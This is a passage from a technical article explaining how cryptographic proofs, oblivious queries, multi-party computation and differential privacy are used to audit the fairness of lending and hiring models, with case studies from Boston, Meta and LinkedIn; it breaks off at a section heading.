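| Constant | −20, or 81 | 30 | 92 |

For an applicant with four years in a job and five without a missed payment, the lender reports a score of 3. It combines the tags in the same way as the weights, which gives 4 × 24 + 5 × 41 + 92 = 393, or 90 modulo 101. The checker combines the masks, which gives 170, and adds 7 × 3 to get 191. This is also 90 modulo 101, so the score came from the fixed weights. To get a false score of −1 accepted, the lender would need the tag 62, which it cannot calculate without the key.

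Real systems use much larger numbers and don't reveal the score, since a few scores would be enough to work out the weights. They prove only that the score is above or below zero, which takes many more steps.

### A certificate for each applicant

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that sends each applicant a fairness certificate with the decision. The certificate measures individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get the same result. It is a distance, ε. Anyone whose unprotected attributes are within ε of the applicant's would get the same decision, whatever their protected attributes.

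To find ε, the software sets the protected attribute to each possible value in turn, measures how far the applicant is from the nearest point where the decision would change, and keeps the smallest distance. Suppose the lender's model also subtracted one point for members of group B. The applicant above would score 3 in group A and 2 in group B. The distances would be 3/√13 = 0.83 and 2/√13 = 0.55, so the certificate would be 0.55.

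Proving exact distances for a neural network takes a lot of computation, so FairProof proves a lower bound. On a German credit dataset, each certificate took about 1.17 minutes to generate and was 43.5 KB. The system also relies on the lender having committed to its model, a step Yadav and colleagues did not implement.

FairProof can't detect most disparate impact. The hiring software in the opening example ignores group membership, so changing an applicant's group would not affect the certificate. Every applicant could receive a good certificate even though the software has an impact ratio of 0.70.

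### Proving group rates for live decisions

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, designed a system that proves group fairness and leaves the slow proofs until after the applicant has gone. It has three phases:

1. Certification. The lender commits to a model and a test dataset, then proves to the auditor that the gap between the groups' selection rates is below a public threshold.
2. Decisions. The applicant sends signed facts and the lender returns a signed decision. The applicant's software hashes the facts and the decision together and sends the hash to the auditor. If the records later disagree, the signatures show who changed them.
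3. Audit. The lender commits to its full list of applications and decisions and proves the group rates. Spot checks then test whether the entries match the applicants' hashes and came from the certified model.

Spot checks work because the number needed hardly depends on the number of decisions. If the lender used another model for 1% of applicants, 500 random checks would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one case, whether there were ten thousand decisions or ten million. But that 1% could fall entirely within a small group. If group B makes up 5% of applicants, the lender could have changed the result for a fifth of the group. The auditor should therefore base the number of checks on the size of the smallest group.

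Franzese and colleagues compare the running times:

| | While the applicant waits | Afterwards, per decision |
|---|---|---|
| FairProof, 130 weights | 236 seconds | 80 seconds |
| OATH, logistic regression | 0.23 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
| OATH, 130 weights | 0.23 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
| OATH, 42.5 million weights | 0.23 seconds | 9.7 seconds |

OATH is faster than FairProof, but the two systems prove different things. *FairZK* (2025) describes a newer system and reports that it proves the fairness of logistic regression models, a simple type of model, 96 to 161 times faster than OATH in tests with the same underlying proof software.

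OATH hides the applicants' data from the auditor but not from the lender. The lender needs to know each person's group because the certified model uses a separate cut-off score for each group. A deployer that is not allowed to hold protected attributes would have to combine OATH's commitments with secret-shared attributes, which Franzese and colleagues do not attempt. They also assume that the lender, the auditor and the applicants don't collude, that applicants report their data truthfully and that nobody invents applicants. The employer that added nine fictitious hires from group B would violate the last assumption.

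### Commit first, sample afterwards

Certifying a model before anyone uses it requires test data. Luck and colleagues found that six of nine published certification schemes could, in at least some settings, approve a model that lacks the certified property on new data. They say the cryptography in these schemes is sound but proves the property only for the data used in the audit.

Their own security definition covers the whole population from which the test data come. It has four requirements:

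- Completeness: a model that is fair in the population passes, except with a small probability.
- Binding: the deployer cannot change the model after committing to it.
- Zero knowledge: the auditor learns nothing about the model except that it is fair.
- Relaxed soundness: a model whose disparity in the population exceeds a slightly looser limit fails with high probability, even if the deployer cheats.

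The limit has to be looser because a sample only estimates the population's rates.

Luck and colleagues prove that a simple protocol meets this definition. The deployer first commits to its model. The auditor then draws a random sample from the population and sends it to the deployer, which proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on that sample. This order makes the test data independent of the model, since the deployer can't adapt a fixed model to people the auditor has not yet chosen. The protocol works with any standard commitment and proof system.

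The protocol also determines how many people the auditor needs. Let t be the largest acceptable gap between two groups' selection rates, and δ a margin for sampling error. The model passes if the gap in the sample is at most t + 2δ, and the auditor can then conclude that the gap in the population is at most t + 4δ. The probability of failing a fair model, or of passing one with a gap above t + 4δ, is at most

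4e<sup>−2nδ²</sup>

where n is the number of people in the smaller group. Solving for n gives these minimums:

| Largest gap the audit might miss | 5% chance of error | 0.1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| t + 0.20 | 877 | 1,659 |
| t + 0.10 | 3,506 | 6,636 |
| t + 0.05 | 14,023 | 26,541 |

If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the population, reaching the bottom-right figure of 26,541 people per group requires a random sample of about 265,000 people. With 100 people per group, as in the running example, and a 5% chance of error, the audit could miss a gap of t + 0.59, so its guarantee is nearly worthless. The formula is cautious because it holds whatever the selection rates are. A normal approximation suggests that about 7,600 people per group would be enough, instead of 26,541.

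An auditor can use each sample only once, because the deployer has seen it by the end of the audit and could tailor its next model to it. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting new data each time, using MPC to hide the data during the audit, or continuously auditing real users' data. Auditors should also limit the number of attempts. If each audit has a 5% chance of error, a deployer that submitted unfair models to 20 separate audits could have up to a 64% chance of passing at least one.

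### Hiding the auditor's questions

Many auditors can only send questions to a system and read the answers. The deployer may recognise these questions and answer them differently from a customer's. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

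A deployer can often hide an excess gap by changing a few answers. The minimum number is the excess multiplied by the size of the smaller group. In an audit of 400 people, split equally between two groups, a deployer can hide an excess of 0.01 by changing two answers.

Godinot and colleagues' protocol, published in August 2026, hides the audit questions in a larger set. The auditor and the deployer agree on a list of candidate cases, and the deployer records its answer to each. The auditor then reads the answers to a secret random selection of cases by private information retrieval, a way to look up a database entry without revealing which one. For each lookup, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 for the case it wants and a 0 for every other. The deployer multiplies these by its answers and adds the results without decrypting anything, which leaves only the wanted answer. A published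 digest stops the deployer from changing its answers halfway through. One lookup in a 128 MiB table took 28 milliseconds.

The protocol doesn't detect lies by itself. To catch them, the auditor includes some cases for which it already knows the deployed model's answer, for example because someone submitted them as an ordinary customer. In a simulation by Godinot and colleagues, a deployer tried to hide half of a racial gap of 0.164 in predictions of reoffending. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, it had to change 39 answers, and 50 known cases had a 68% chance of exposing it. When the auditor hid the same number of questions among 2,778 candidates, the deployer had to change 156 answers, and the chance of exposure rose to 90%. On a hate-speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of cases, hiding the questions raised the chance only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

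The improvement may be smaller than this. The 156 changes remove the whole gap, which is more than the deployer needs. By a normal approximation, about 94 changes would give the deployer the 80% chance of passing that the simulation assumed, and the auditor would catch the deployer about 75% of the time. A longer candidate list doesn't help much by itself, because the number of false answers grows in proportion to the list and a known case is no more likely to be among them.

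Godinot and colleagues call the protocol a proof of concept. The deployer knows the candidate list and can still adjust its answers across the whole list. Results from a list that doesn't resemble the real users are also weak evidence of how the system treats them. Running the committed model on hidden inputs would prevent the deployer from seeing any list, but it would require much more computation.

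### Auditors who share only counts

A single auditor may not have enough realistic cases. Hospitals or employers could each test a model with their own records, but they can't easily share them. In the protocol from *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, October 2026), each auditor shares only four numbers: how many people it asked about in each of the two groups, and how many in each group received a positive answer. Adding up these counts gives the same gap between the groups that one auditor with all the records would find. Averaging the auditors' separate gaps does not give this result, because their records contain different proportions of each group.

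An auditor working for the deployer could invent its counts. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones were enough to make a gap of 0.23 appear to be below 0.05, an acceptable level.

Proofs of correct calculation don't prevent this. FAAS, a system Toreini and colleagues described in 2023, lets several parties compute a fairness figure that others can check. It uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that each encrypted contribution is well formed, but Biswas and colleagues point out that such proofs cannot show whether the contributions reflect the model's real answers.

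Their protocol, AUDITOPUS, instead compares each auditor's reports with its own earlier ones. Auditors ask 300 questions per round and report their counts. If a new report differs from the auditor's earlier ones by S standard deviations, the other auditors multiply it by 1/(1 + S)², with S capped at 8. Suppose an auditor has reported positive answers for half of a group and then reports 150 out of 150. That is about 12 standard deviations away, so the cap applies and the report is multiplied by 1/81. An honest auditor with unusual records keeps its influence because its reports are consistently unusual.

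Biswas and colleagues tested this on a language model that predicted people's occupations from their biographies, with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones. Unfair models passed in 97% of runs without the defence and 3% with it. In the hardest case, a model with a gap of 0.063, just above the limit of 0.05, passed in 20% of runs when 19 of the 39 auditors were dishonest.

These results depend on the attackers constantly adjusting their lies to the honest reports. An attacker who repeats the same lie in every round looks consistent. Biswas and colleagues argue that such an attacker could no longer cancel out the honest counts, but one who has already learned the size of the gap from the deployer may not need to adjust. They also assume that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate, that the honest auditors' records together represent the population and that the deployer can't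 recognise audit questions. They caution that no audit can establish fairness with certainty.

### Complete logs and attested hardware

Audits of live decisions avoid the problem of choosing test cases, since they cover the people the system actually affected, but they need a complete log. If the employer in the running example left 13 rejected applicants from group B out of the log, that group's selection rate would become 35 out of 87 and the impact ratio would rise from 0.70 to 0.80, just enough to pass. This could happen even if every remaining decision had a valid proof of inference.

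In OATH, the hashes that applicants send to the auditor can reveal missing applications, because a hash for a missing application has no matching entry. Not every applicant has to send one. If each of the 13 applicants had a 20% chance of doing so, the auditor would have about a 95% chance of holding at least one unmatched hash. The software that sends the hashes should not come from the employer, which could switch it off for selected applicants. Alternatively, an independent body could register each application before the employer decides on it.

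The log must also contain the final decision. A proof of inference shows what the model recommended, but a recruiter may have overruled it.

Attested hardware is an alternative to zero-knowledge proofs. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what runs there. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, that contains the hash of the program loaded there. A deployer could run its model in the sealed area and issue each decision with a signature that identifies the model. The processor runs the model normally, so this could work for models far too large for zero-knowledge proofs.

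The auditor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, as Godinot and colleagues note, and the deployer has to install suitable machines. An attestation also doesn't cover decisions made outside the sealed area. A lender could run the certified model there for some applicants and a harsher one on an ordinary server for the rest, so the auditor still needs a complete log with a valid signature on every entry.

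## What the published result can reveal about individuals

A secure protocol hides everything except its output, but the output can reveal someone's group. Suppose the employer in the running example had selected nobody from group B. The audit would report a selection rate of 0 for that group. The employer knows whom it selected, so if everyone stated their group, it would learn that all the people it selected belong to group A. A selection rate of 1.00 for a group would likewise reveal that nobody the employer rejected belongs to that group.

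Comparing two audits can also reveal a person's group. Suppose an audit of 200 applicants gives an impact ratio of 0.70. The employer then rejects one late applicant and repeats the audit with 201 people. If she belongs to group B, that group's selection rate falls to 35/101 and the ratio falls to 0.693. If she belongs to group A, that group's rate falls to 50/101 and the ratio rises to 0.707. Either way, the employer learns her group, although both audits worked as designed. Exact results, which He and colleagues count as an advantage of MPC, make this inference possible.

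### Choosing a model to expose someone

*Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) studies companies in which only a compliance team may see protected attributes. Model developers can ask the team for the gap between two groups' selection rates on a test dataset, and they know everything in that dataset except the protected attributes. To learn which group one person belongs to, they can submit a model that selects only her. If each group has 100 people, her group's selection rate will be 0.01 higher than the other's, so the direction of the gap reveals her group.

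A compliance team would probably notice a model that accepts only one person. But two ordinary models reveal just as much about her if they differ only in their decision about her, because subtracting one gap from the other gives the same 0.01.

If one group is small, developers can learn everyone's group with fewer queries than there are people. They can use compressed sensing, which recovers a list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. Hamman and colleagues tested this on 100 people from a dataset of US incomes, about a tenth of them Black. They made 40 models by adding small random amounts to one model's scores and asked for the gap in average scores each time. From these 40 answers, they recovered the race of all 100 people. For 1,000 people, 400 queries were enough. The 40 models were almost equally accurate, so an accuracy check would not have exposed the attack.

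Publishing the size of the gap without its direction does little to protect individuals' privacy. The developers can still sort people into two groups, and they can often tell which group is the minority because it is smaller.

The same attack is possible in any MPC audit in which the deployer chooses the model and receives an exact figure. It can also work on recorded decisions, because an employer could enter a decision of 1 for one applicant and 0 for everyone else. The protocol would accept these valid inputs. Auditing one complete log, with decisions that match what applicants were told, would prevent this.

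### Minimum group sizes and pass-or-fail results

A simple precaution is to withhold results for groups with fewer than, say, 30 members. This protects a group of one, but not a group of 50 from which the employer selected nobody. Nor does it stop a reader from subtracting the results of an audit of 200 people from those of an audit of 201. Even within one audit, a reader who knows that 200 people applied and that groups A and B have 120 and 72 members can work out that the withheld group has eight members.

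A workable rule therefore has to set minimums for group size and for the numbers of people selected and rejected. It also has to withhold enough other figures that readers can't work out the hidden ones by subtraction, and someone has to refuse audits that are nearly identical to earlier ones. According to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), LinkedIn combines minimum group sizes with legal approval and bans on certain measurements.

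Publishing only a pass or a fail reveals much less, but it can still reveal which group a person belongs to when the result is close to the threshold. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.80, which just passes the four-fifths rule. The employer then repeats the audit with one selected applicant marked as rejected. If she belongs to group B, the ratio falls to 0.78 and the employer fails, but if she belongs to group A, it rises to 0.82 and the employer passes. An employer that doesn't know its ratio could find the threshold by changing one decision at a time until the result changes.

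### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result, whatever else they know. It does this by adding random noise. Let M be the audit, including the noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's protected attribute. The audit is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

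Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller privacy budget, ε, gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.65, so any result is at most 1.65 times as likely if an applicant belongs to group B as if she belongs to group A. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that she belonged to group B could justifiably raise that estimate to at most about 62% after reading the result, even if they knew everyone else's group.

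The usual definition compares datasets that differ in one person's whole record. Hamman and colleagues use the narrower version given here because the developers already have the rest of the data. The narrower version suits an employer that knows who applied, but it doesn't hide from outsiders whether someone applied.

The Laplace mechanism achieves this guarantee by adding noise x with the probability density

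(1/2b) × e<sup>−|x|/b</sup>, where b = Δ/ε

Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one person's data can change the figure. One person can change a count by at most 1, so b is 2 when ε = 0.5. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × b, or about 2.8, and about 95% of draws fall between −6 and 6.

Suppose the published count is 40. The noise must be 5 if the true count is 35, and 4 if it is 36. The noise's probability density at 4 is e<sup>0.5</sup> times its density at 5, which equals the limit.

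In the running example, the parties can publish two noisy counts, the number of people selected from group B and the number rejected. Each applicant affects only one of these, so publishing both still uses a total budget of 0.5. Subtracting the counts from the known totals of 85 selected and 115 rejected gives the figures for group A. If the noise turns group B's 35 selected and 65 rejected into 37 and 62, the impact ratio appears to be 0.79 instead of 0.70. About 7% of the time, the noise would make this employer appear to pass the four-fifths rule.

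The table compares the noise with sampling error for a group whose true selection rate is 0.50. The figures are approximate standard deviations of the published rate at ε = 0.5.

| Group size | Error from noise | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The noise is negligible in a group of 1,000 people, but it makes the counts for a group of eight useless, since four selected and four rejected could easily appear as seven and two. The noise outweighs sampling error in groups smaller than about 4/ε², which is 16 people at ε = 0.5 and 400 at ε = 0.1.

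Adding noise to the counts distorts the result much less than adding it to the gap between selection rates. In the worst case, a group has only two members, and moving one of them to the other group can change the gap by about 0.5. Noise large enough to hide that change would typically shift the running example's gap of 0.15 by 0.70. Hamman and colleagues propose a method based on smooth sensitivity, which accounts for the actual group sizes. By their formula, the typical shift would be 0.24, compared with about 0.02 when the noise is added to the counts.

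### Noise that neither party can subtract

If the employer drew the noise, it could subtract that noise from the published count. If each party contributed half of the variance, the employer could still subtract its own half, and the remaining noise would be too small to guarantee the promised ε. *Inherit Differential Privacy in Distributed Setting* (2016) found this flaw in several published protocols.

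Each party could instead add enough noise to give full protection by itself. With two parties, this would raise the standard deviation from 2.8 to 4.0. But the employer could then add 5 to the number selected from group B and pass this off as noise. *Benchmarking Secure Sampling Protocols for Differential Privacy* (Fu and Wang, 2024) describes a statistical test of whether noise follows the right distribution, but such a test needs many draws, and a small audit may use only two.

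It is safer for the parties to generate the noise jointly, inside the protocol:

1. Each party secretly enters random bits. Suppose the employer enters 1011 and the third party enters 0110.
2. The protocol compares the bits and writes 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1101. If at least one party's bits are random, so is the result, and neither party sees it.
3. The protocol reads 1101 as 13/16, or about 0.81, and looks this up in a table of cumulative probabilities. At ε = 0.5, whole-number noise is at most 1 with probability 0.77 and at most 2 with probability 0.86, so the noise is 2.
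4. The parties add their shares of the noise to their shares of the count and reveal only the sum.

Real systems use many more bits. With malicious security, the employer cannot predict or influence the noise. Fu and Wang found that the fastest protocols with this level of security build the noise one bit at a time instead of using a table. Adding up noise that each party draws alone is much faster, but requires the parties to be honest.

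Some systems that generate noise jointly still leak information. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (Fu and Wang, August 2026) identified a flaw in six published designs that draw noise of a standard size and multiply it by a public factor. For example, if a system stores numbers in steps of 0.25 and multiplies the noise by 3, the scaled noise is always a multiple of 0.75. If the published count is 36.5, the true count could be 35, with noise of 1.5, but not 36, because noise of 0.5 is impossible.

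The researchers rebuilt the noise generators of two of these systems from their published descriptions. For factors of 2 or more, they could almost always tell which of two datasets differing in one record had produced a result. Drawing whole-number noise at the right scale from the start avoids the flaw and suits an audit that publishes counts.

### Repeated audits

Privacy losses add up when the parties audit the same people again with fresh noise. Twelve monthly audits at ε = 0.5 have a total ε of 6, and e<sup>6</sup> is about 400, so little protection remains. Averaging the 12 published counts would reduce the standard deviation of the noise from 2.8 to 0.8, so an observer could guess the exact count nearly half the time. Keeping the total at 0.5 would require an ε of about 0.04 per audit, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise in each count to 34.

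The privacy budget can run out faster than it seems. In one system that Fu and Wang attacked, each query runs for five rounds, and removing one user changes three of the published figures in each round. A query therefore uses 15 times the budget of a single figure.

Auditing new applicants doesn't use up the budget of earlier ones, and republishing an old result uses no budget. An employer could therefore audit each month's applicants once, at ε = 0.5, without weakening anyone's protection. Protection does weaken if the same people apply repeatedly or if the employer also computes a new figure for the whole year. An independent party has to track the budget, because a deployer that could request unlimited audits could average out the noise.

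### When noisy results are reliable

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether people released from prison would reoffend and the other predicting who had public health insurance. The auditor received only noisy counts of right and wrong predictions for each racial group. The results were reliable with 1,000 people when ε was about 0.5 or more, and an ε of 0.05 was enough with more than 5,000.

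Zaccour and colleagues use "reliable" to mean that the auditor was very unlikely to draw the wrong conclusion, such as finding bias against the wrong group. The estimates themselves could still be quite inaccurate. When the models were made highly biased and the audit used 1,000 people and ε = 0.5, only 41% of the estimates for the reoffending model and 8% of those for the insurance model fell within the full audit's 95% confidence interval. Most of this loss of accuracy came from the smaller samples. Even without noise, only 50% of the estimates for the reoffending model fell within the interval with about 1,550 people, and only 20% of those for the insurance model did with about 2,000.

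Zaccour and colleagues conclude that noisy counts are suitable for publication if auditors know the sample size and ε, but that they should not replace access to individual records. They warn against synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones. In their tests, synthetic data consistently understated disparities, and one generator made even highly biased models look fair.

*Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (Vologdin, Tao and Gilad, 2026) proposes three measures of how strongly an outcome depends on a protected attribute. The first compares the observed share of people in each combination of group and outcome with the share expected if group and outcome were unrelated. The second estimates how many records someone would have to add or remove to make them unrelated. The third adds up the contributions of the records that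 deviate most.

These measures work best on large datasets. In tests at ε = 1 on a dataset of about 49,000 people, they correctly showed that income depended more on sex than on race. For the comparison of shares, the average error from noise is 16/(nε), where n is the number of people. In the running example, the true value is 0.011 and the average error at ε = 0.5 would be 0.16. Reducing the error to a tenth of the true value would take about 28,000 applicants. Noisy counts are therefore far more accurate for a simple audit of selection rates.

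Vologdin and colleagues also show how badly noise can distort ordinary statistics for small groups. In records of about 11,800 criminal defendants, the median risk score for one category of charge was about 2, but the noisy figure was −6.3.

### Who loses accuracy

Noise distorts the results most for the smallest groups, as *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) also notes. These are often ethnic minorities or combinations such as older women from one minority. In the earlier example of 48 combinations, each group has only about four people, so noisy selection rates are meaningless.

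A minimum group size doesn't help people in small groups either, because it removes them from the results. But it does make the gap in the evidence obvious, whereas a noisy rate of 0.78 for eight people can look like a finding, and a bare pass or fail can hide the gap completely.

The best choice depends on who receives the result. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality can receive exact counts from a single audit, including those for small groups, and can investigate individual cases. Figures for the public need noise if the groups are large enough for the figures to remain useful, or a minimum group size if the audit happens only once. Results for a deployer that can test one model after another need both noise and a fixed privacy budget, because the deployer can still compare results across audits when they are limited to verdicts or to groups above a minimum size.

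Pooling applicants over time would make small groups easier to audit. If a group has eight applicants a year, pooling ten years of data would reduce the error that noise adds to its selection rate from 0.25 to about 0.025. But the group would wait a decade for the result, and the employer might have replaced its software several times by then.

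## Systems built at Meta, LinkedIn and InfoJobs

Employers in Boston used MPC to measure pay gaps several years before Meta applied it to AI. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the mayor's office and local employers, compares pay by sex and race every two years. Employers volunteer the payroll records of their full-time staff. Software from Boston University secret-shares the records (Boston University, *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline*, 2023), and the council receives only combined figures.

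In 2025, 101 organisations supplied 125,000 records, covering about 11% of the area's employees. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) gives the gaps in cents per dollar:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men, base pay | 21 | 12 |
| Women compared with men, including performance pay | 30 | 18 |
| Employees of colour compared with white employees | 27 | 31 |

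The gender gap narrowed partly because more women reached senior posts and partly because men's pay fell. The researchers could not tell from the data why it fell. A change in the mix of employers might also have affected the figures, since it can move an average even if nobody's pay changes. The data covered about 156,000 workers in 2021, according to the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *BWWC 2021 Annual Report Data* (2021), so participation has since dropped by a fifth.

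The council chooses the measures and publishes the averages, but outsiders cannot check an employer's payroll entries or find out which employers have the widest gaps. Kim Borman, the council's executive director, says employers trust it because it does "not point fingers at them". Massachusetts has since partnered with Boston University to use the university's platform for reports on the statewide wage gap, according to the university's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close*.

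### Meta's survey of Instagram users

Independent civil rights auditors had told Meta that it was responsible for ensuring that its algorithms did not have unfair effects. Austin (2021), the head of Meta's civil rights team, replied in the post *Race Data Measurement and Meta’s Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products* that the company lacked the data to know whether people of different races had different experiences. Meta planned to fill the gap with BISG estimates, based on surnames and postal codes, and a voluntary survey protected by MPC.

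The survey began in July 2022. Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) and Instagram (2022) describe how it worked:

1. A notice in the Instagram feed invited a random selection of US users to state their race or ethnicity. Anyone who clicked on it went to a page run by the polling company YouGov, under a new random ID.
2. YouGov stored the answer with the random ID but did not know whose account it was. Meta kept the list linking IDs to accounts but did not see the answers.
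3. YouGov split each answer into additive shares for four partners: Northeastern University, Texas Southern University, the University of Central Florida and Oasis Labs, a privacy company that helped design the system. YouGov was to delete the original answers within 30 days.
4. To test a model, Meta would calculate a number for each respondent, such as the model's output, and send the encrypted numbers to the partners with the random IDs. It would also specify which racial group to add up.
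5. The partners would compute the group's total, add noise for differential privacy and return the encrypted result to Meta.

Comparing groups of different sizes requires each group's size as well as its total, and Meta could find the size by entering 1 for every respondent. If a model's scores for 6,000 Black respondents added up to 4,200, for example, their average score would be 0.70, which Meta could compare with the average for white respondents. Meta suggested using the system to check whether Instagram's ranking gave some groups' posts disproportionate reach.

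Meta could also have tried the earlier trick of entering 1 for one person and 0 for everyone else. The noise added to the total hides one person's contribution only if that contribution has a limit. Noise designed for values between 0 and 1 would not hide an entry of one million. Zero-knowledge range proofs can prevent such entries by showing that each encrypted number lies within a permitted range. Oasis Labs' *Privacy-Preserving AI* lists them among the system's components.

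Linking an answer to an account required cooperation between organisations:

| | Knows whose account it is | Knows the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | No |
| YouGov | No | Until it deletes the answer |
| Each of the four partners | No | No, holds only a share |

Meta could have learned someone's race by working with YouGov before YouGov deleted the survey answers, or with all four partners afterwards. Instagram told users that none of these organisations could link answers to accounts, which is true only if they do not pool their data. YouGov was the weakest point because it read every answer. Splitting the answers on users' own devices would have removed the risk of a single organisation exposing them.

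Meta chose what to measure, and its analysts needed approval from an internal committee of civil rights, legal, policy and technical staff, and from a separate privacy review. Although the universities ran the calculations, only Meta could read the results, so they could not have contradicted the company if it had published only favourable findings. Sending the totals to one of the universities as well would have allowed an outside check without exposing anyone's answer.

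Meta does not appear to have published any findings from the survey. A January progress report, Meta (2023), says the project had started but gives neither the number of responses nor a result. Two months later, Austin's *An Update on Meta’s Civil Rights Progress* (2023) listed highlights of the company's civil rights work since 2021, but included no survey result. Axios' *Meta to study race of Instagram users* (2022) reported that Meta hoped working with an outside group would make people more comfortable sharing their race, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did without a response rate. There is also no public evidence that Meta changed any product because of the survey.

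Meta's system for delivering housing advertisements has had more outside scrutiny, although it relies on estimated race. Under a settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an advertisement with those eligible to see it and adjusts delivery to reduce the difference. Meta and the department agreed on the compliance measures, and an outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checks the results. A Justice Department document covers Guidehouse's verification for May to August 2024.

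*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that Meta adds differential-privacy noise to its compliance figures but has not told Guidehouse the value of ε. Without ε, Guidehouse cannot judge how much the noise may have changed a figure. Still, the settlement gave an outsider a role in checking the results and required Meta to change how it delivers advertisements, while the Instagram survey did neither, though its cryptography was stronger.

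### How LinkedIn estimates race

LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity data for only about 6% of its US members, and an audit based only on those members would describe an unusually senior group. Among them, 35% of white members and 33% of Black members held senior roles, compared with LinkedIn's estimates of 23% and 22% for its US members overall.

*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) explains why LinkedIn rejected several simpler methods. The company could have inferred race from members' stated affiliations, but it did not want to assign anyone a race. Statistical corrections for nonresponse were not reliable enough to guide decisions. LinkedIn also considered storing the data encrypted and decrypting it for each test, but staff would then have worked with readable records about identifiable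 people.

LinkedIn instead built a system called PPRE, which creates new estimates for each test and deletes them afterwards. Two of its teams run the system. The testing team handles the race data, and the product team has the results of the AI system under test.

The testing team first uses BISG, with tables from the 2010 census, to give each member a probability for each of six racial and ethnic categories. The team then adds the self-reported answers, after randomly changing some of them. With six categories, it keeps a true answer with probability

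e<sup>ε</sup> / (e<sup>ε</sup> + 5)

LinkedIn sets ε at 4.5, so it keeps 94.74% of answers and replaces the rest with a random different category. Only 6% of members answered, so the replacements affect about 0.3% of all members and change the results little. But an ε of 4.5 also provides little privacy, since a recorded answer can be up to 90 times as likely for someone of one race as for someone of another, compared with 1.65 times at an ε of 0.5. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that 4.5 is high and say the system also relies on encryption, deletion and internal approval rules.

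Self-reported answers would still stand out, because they put someone in one category with certainty. The testing team lowers any probability above 0.825 by a small random amount and spreads the difference over the other categories. Someone who told LinkedIn that she is Black might be assigned a 0.8 probability of being Black and a combined 0.2 probability of belonging to other groups. This makes her answer look like an estimate, but it also slightly blurs the difference between groups.

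### LinkedIn's encrypted calculation

The two teams match their records with the same kind of double encryption as in the register example, where each side raised the IDs to its own secret power. After generating their keys, they proceed as follows:

1. The testing team encrypts the member IDs and the race probabilities under separate keys, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
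2. The product team encrypts the IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and returns them.
3. The product team encrypts its own list of member IDs and test results, such as whether the model made a mistake about each member, and sends it to the testing team.
4. The testing team encrypts these IDs a second time, matches the two lists and deletes the IDs.
5. The testing team decrypts the race probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached. It uses them to compute weighted totals of the test results, which remain encrypted.
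6. The product team decrypts the totals and calculates a rate for each group.

If pᵢ is the probability that member i belongs to a group and vᵢ is the test result, the group's rate is

Σ pᵢvᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 of being Black, and the model makes a mistake about the first and third. The estimated error rate for Black members is (0.8 + 0.3) / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.3) ≈ 0.92. The encryption works on whole numbers, so the testing team multiplies the probabilities by 10 and gets totals of 11 and 12.

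To hide these totals, the testing team multiplies both by the same random number, say 7. The product team sees 77 and 84, which give the same rate. The version Osoba and colleagues describe is weak, because the product team can divide both numbers by their greatest common divisor, 7, and recover 11 and 12. With larger totals, this method will usually recover either the exact figures or a simple fraction of them. It doesn't reveal anyone's race, but it does reveal the group totals that the step is supposed to hide.

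This form of homomorphic encryption can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones, but cannot sort or compare them. The product team therefore does all sorting and comparing before it encrypts its results. To estimate sampling error, the testing team draws 1,000 random samples from the matched records, allowing repeats, and computes encrypted totals for each. The spread of the resulting rates gives a confidence interval for each group.

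In 2024, Badrinarayanan and colleagues reported that the system processed two lists of a million records in about eight minutes and two lists of 20 million in under an hour. Their sample measurements left out the homomorphic encryption, but Osoba and colleagues have since tested the complete system. They created artificial rankings for 40,000 searches, with known differences between neighbouring candidates. The encrypted calculation came within 0.0003 of every true value they report.

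That test shows that the encrypted arithmetic is accurate, but it does not check the race estimates. To check those, LinkedIn compared them with members' own answers. Adding first names to the model did not meaningfully improve it, and using first names instead of location made it worse for smaller groups. LinkedIn could not use this comparison to measure accuracy for the 94% of members who had not answered.

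### What LinkedIn found in production

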